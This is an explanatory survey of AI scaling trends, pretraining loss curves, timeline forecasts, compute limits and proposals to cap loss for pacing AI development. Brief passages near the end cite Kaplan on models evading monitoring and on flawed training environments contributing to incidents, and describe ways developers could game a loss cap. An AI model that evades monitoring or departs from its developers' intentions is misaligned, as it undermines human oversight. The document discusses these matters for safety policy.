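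The 2024 reports were partly right, because the base models under most of OpenAI's products barely improved for almost three years. But Orion (GPT-4.5), the model those reports were about, had a lower loss than GPT-4, so more compute had improved prediction. OpenAI then went back to weaker base models, presumably because GPT-4.5 cost so much to run, and its other base models didn't match GPT-4.5's loss until 2026.

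Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the chart is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. He also relays a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss divided among fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress after GPT-4. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

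Ord also objects that the test text is code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they might improve on this test without becoming better predictors in general. The best evidence against this comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of such models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. This suggests that code is a reasonable test of general prediction, although OpenAI could still have shifted towards code more sharply than the developers of open models did.

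### Did OpenAI stop scaling, or did scaling stop working?

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation of the break. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI then had better methods and computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, so several larger runs could follow quickly. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation.

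If gw is right, the flat stretch is not evidence against the scaling law, and the steep one does not show that pretraining has permanently sped up, because a company can catch up on two years of delayed work only once.

Anthropic's loss curve fits this reading. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to Pachocki's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared directly. A general failure of pretraining in 2024 should have flattened both curves.

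In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher and textbook author Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation of what he had been saying since 2025, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, and that reasoning was getting the attention. He would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This reservation is larger than his title suggests, because a scaling law relates loss to compute, while both companies plot loss against the date.

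If OpenAI had increased its pretraining compute at the industry's pace of about fivefold a year, GPT-5.2 would have used about 84 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-3's exponent of 0.048 would then predict a loss of 0.74, but GPT-5.2's loss stayed close to GPT-4's 0.91. (The exponent comes from web text and ignores the floor, so 0.74 is only a rough estimate.) Either OpenAI put far less compute into its base models than the industry trend suggests, or the scaling law failed badly. The chart alone is compatible with both explanations. GPT-4.5 is evidence that OpenAI used less compute, because that larger run did reduce the loss. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so outsiders can't tell whether its loss fell as far as the law predicts.

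The steep part of the chart has the same defect, because loss can fall when a company uses more compute or when better algorithms and data get more out of each operation. The falls in 2026 show that pretraining had not stopped improving for good, but not how much compute each improvement took, which was a large part of the complaint in 2024.

### Ability without lower loss

Meanwhile, OpenAI's products improved greatly even though their base models hardly changed. GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released eleven months later, had similar pretraining loss. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores about 127 and o3 about 149. Almost all of that 22-point gain came from post-training and from letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets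 it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to tasks.

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, dates the change to the middle or later part of that year, when the slope for the best models roughly doubled, and attributes it almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling only in late 2025. He suspects that both doublings happened because the companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

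The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with the view that ability follows loss closely. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Neither index limits how much models write, so a model with a mediocre base can score well by using long reasoning effectively, and a better base may add less than expected. METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

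Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently for a mathematical reason. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that loss favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and always assigns its answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50 nats. Another model gets 85 right but always assigns its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.70 nats, because each confident mistake adds a large penalty. Ranking by loss would therefore put the less accurate model first. This matters most when the differences in loss are small, as they are between neighbouring models on OpenAI's chart.

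Ivanov gives the most direct estimate of how much recent progress came from outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group (95% interval 35% to 75%). This implies that roughly half of the progress would have happened with no improvement in loss.

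This estimate probably understates the initial effect of post-training. All 19 models could already reason, so it leaves out the jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o3, which was worth 22 points in less than a year. As Ivanov says, the estimate may also not apply to the leading companies, especially if they stopped improving their base models and put all their effort into post-training. No one knows how much post-training alone could achieve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is one reason they doubt that a cap on loss, as Pachocki has proposed, would be enough to slow AI development for long.

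## What scaling trends imply for AI timelines

A scaling law relates loss to compute but doesn't predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Forecasts of when it will, which researchers call timelines, also require estimates of how fast compute will grow, how fast better algorithms and data will make that compute more effective, and how much compute, adjusted for these improvements, that level of ability requires.

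Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. Suppose that these rates, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, hold every year, and that the milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The wait is then

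log(1,000) / log(4 × 3) ≈ 2.8 years.

If compute only doubles each year, the wait is 3.9 years. Changing the requirement makes a bigger difference:

| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Compute 4×, efficiency 3× a year | Compute 2×, efficiency 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000× | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000,000× | 5.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 1,000,000,000× | 8.3 years | 11.6 years |

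Forecasters can't measure the requirement directly because nobody has built the system, so they have to infer it from something they can measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The group guessed what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, then estimated how much effective compute would produce it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it's unclear which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

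In August 2026 these three forecasters, who share a model and discuss the same evidence, gave median dates of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029 respectively for an "automated coder". An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Outsiders don't know the growth rates very well either. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). That is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Anyone who had assumed much larger runs would have credited compute with progress that came from better methods.

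### Power, chips and money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
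| Latency, the delay of steps that chips must do in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It expected power to be the first constraint. The run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train. But more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

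The projection has held up so far. If training compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP per run at the end of 2030, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. Power also looks less restrictive than it did. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although much of that will serve users rather than train models.

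Money may be the harder limit. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would have to spend $150 billion on one four years later. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while training compute is growing fivefold. The largest runs therefore need twice the share of the world's new chips each year, which can't continue for long.

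Larger expansions of compute also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but building a data center takes one to two years and building a new chip factory takes four to five. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argued that investors will want to see returns from each expansion before they pay for the next, and that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

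Spending doesn't show the slowdown yet. That estimate started from OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president later testified that it would triple its compute spending in 2026, to $50 billion. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Supply limits could still cause a slowdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

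Because of these limits, some people expect advanced AI either within a few years or much later. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a tenfold increase in compute would take 5.8 years, compared with 1.4 years at the recent pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, makes a similar calculation and concludes that the next increase in scale as large as the one since ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years. Training text would also run out at about the time budgets stop growing. If the models of around 2030 fall short of advanced AI, reaching it could take decades more.

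The argument is convincing about compute, but a timeline of decades also requires algorithmic progress to slow down. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in 4.6 years, even with the slow growth in compute. Efficiency gains would probably slow somewhat, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

### What moved the forecasts

Most of the big changes in published forecasts since 2025 had little to do with these trends. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, comes closest to being an exception. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. By August he had lowered this to about 15%, and had lowered his figure for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

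Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs might bring very fast progress. Companies did both, but no very large jump followed. GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better base model than its predecessors, which he took as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns to pretraining. He told a reader that he based his update on the whole year and that GPT-5 was only the occasion for it.

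But he based his forecast on time horizons. They had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, and he expected them to double every 170 days from then on. At that pace, models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and he expected the remaining steps to full automation to take well over a year more.

Coding ability then improved faster than he expected. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were a revised version of METR's test, results from newer models, and a shorter estimated doubling time, which Kokotajlo put at four months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.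 That change reflects his judgement about the milestone rather than measured progress, and on a simple exponential trend it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4× in a survey, which would give September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04× and 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2× would give May 2029.

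The November forecast rests mostly on evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

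Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

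This is a big change to base largely on one assessment of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The overall speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for the same share of that smaller speedup, it contributes only about 1.3-fold.

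Lifland and colleagues used several other methods, which gave results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. But several of these also rely on data from Anthropic, including employees' estimates of their own productivity, so the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks.

### The case for a missing idea

All these forecasts assume that AI can reach the milestone by continuing to improve in roughly the ways it already has. Sceptics doubt this, and the missing ability they cite most often is learning continually from experience. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very useful after six months, having absorbed many small corrections and learned how the office works. Language models don't keep learning like this, which is Sutton's main complaint about them. If most valuable work depends on this kind of learning, more effective compute might only produce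 a better first-week employee. The date of advanced AI would then depend on when someone discovers how to make AI learn this way, which can't be predicted from scaling trends.

The usual reply is that the trends already reflect new ideas, such as reasoning models. Since those were introduced in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extrapolating the older trend would have underestimated this progress.

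An AI might also automate AI research without being able to learn every job, and then find the missing idea itself, but only if research doesn't require the ability it lacks. Greenblatt suspects that the skills people use in projects of a few months are enough for projects of several years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for either. METR's findings can't settle this because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The extrapolations are still relevant, but the objection is a good reason to keep a substantial chance of much later dates, as Lifland did in August.

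### Algorithms that need scale

If AI does take over AI research, the next question is how far it could get with the chips that already exist, since new ones take years to arrive. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better algorithms, these would produce better AI researchers, and progress would keep accelerating on almost the same hardware. In many models, this happens if

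r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

is greater than 1.

Measuring r is difficult because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A sparse design might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. If researchers discover the design when runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, part of the measured gain is due to the extra compute, which would not be available during a software intelligence explosion.

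Davidson then uses an example to work out how large the error might be. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. A fairer test would use the new algorithms with the same 10^25 FLOP as in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

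Davidson thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons. But even in this example, the estimated growth rate falls by about a quarter. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91, which is enough to turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown. Only the companies have the real numbers, and Davidson asks them to publish the comparison.

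### Proposals to cap loss

The forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Pachocki has proposed a way to have one. When he published OpenAI's loss curve, he suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. As a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz points out, loss has a clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on loss would cover any of these efficiency gains that improve pretraining, which a cap on compute would miss.

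Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, finds loss useful for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to his figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A cap between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Second, a developer could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

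Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set period before using a new frontier model to develop its successors.

The AI Futures Project shares some of these worries but still supports the cap. Larsen and colleagues illustrate how easy cheating could be with an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice a trick that crude, but perhaps not subtler ones.

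Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the cap prevented them from using. At the illustrative rates above, a year under the cap would leave a company with an unused threefold gain from algorithms and an unused fourfold gain from chips. If it then broke the agreement, it could make up much of the lost year in a single training run. They therefore want limits on algorithmic research as well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes reducing the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities, in its example from 66% to 20%, with auditors checking the company's records. This proposal has a similar weakness, since a company could move the chips back to capabilities work.
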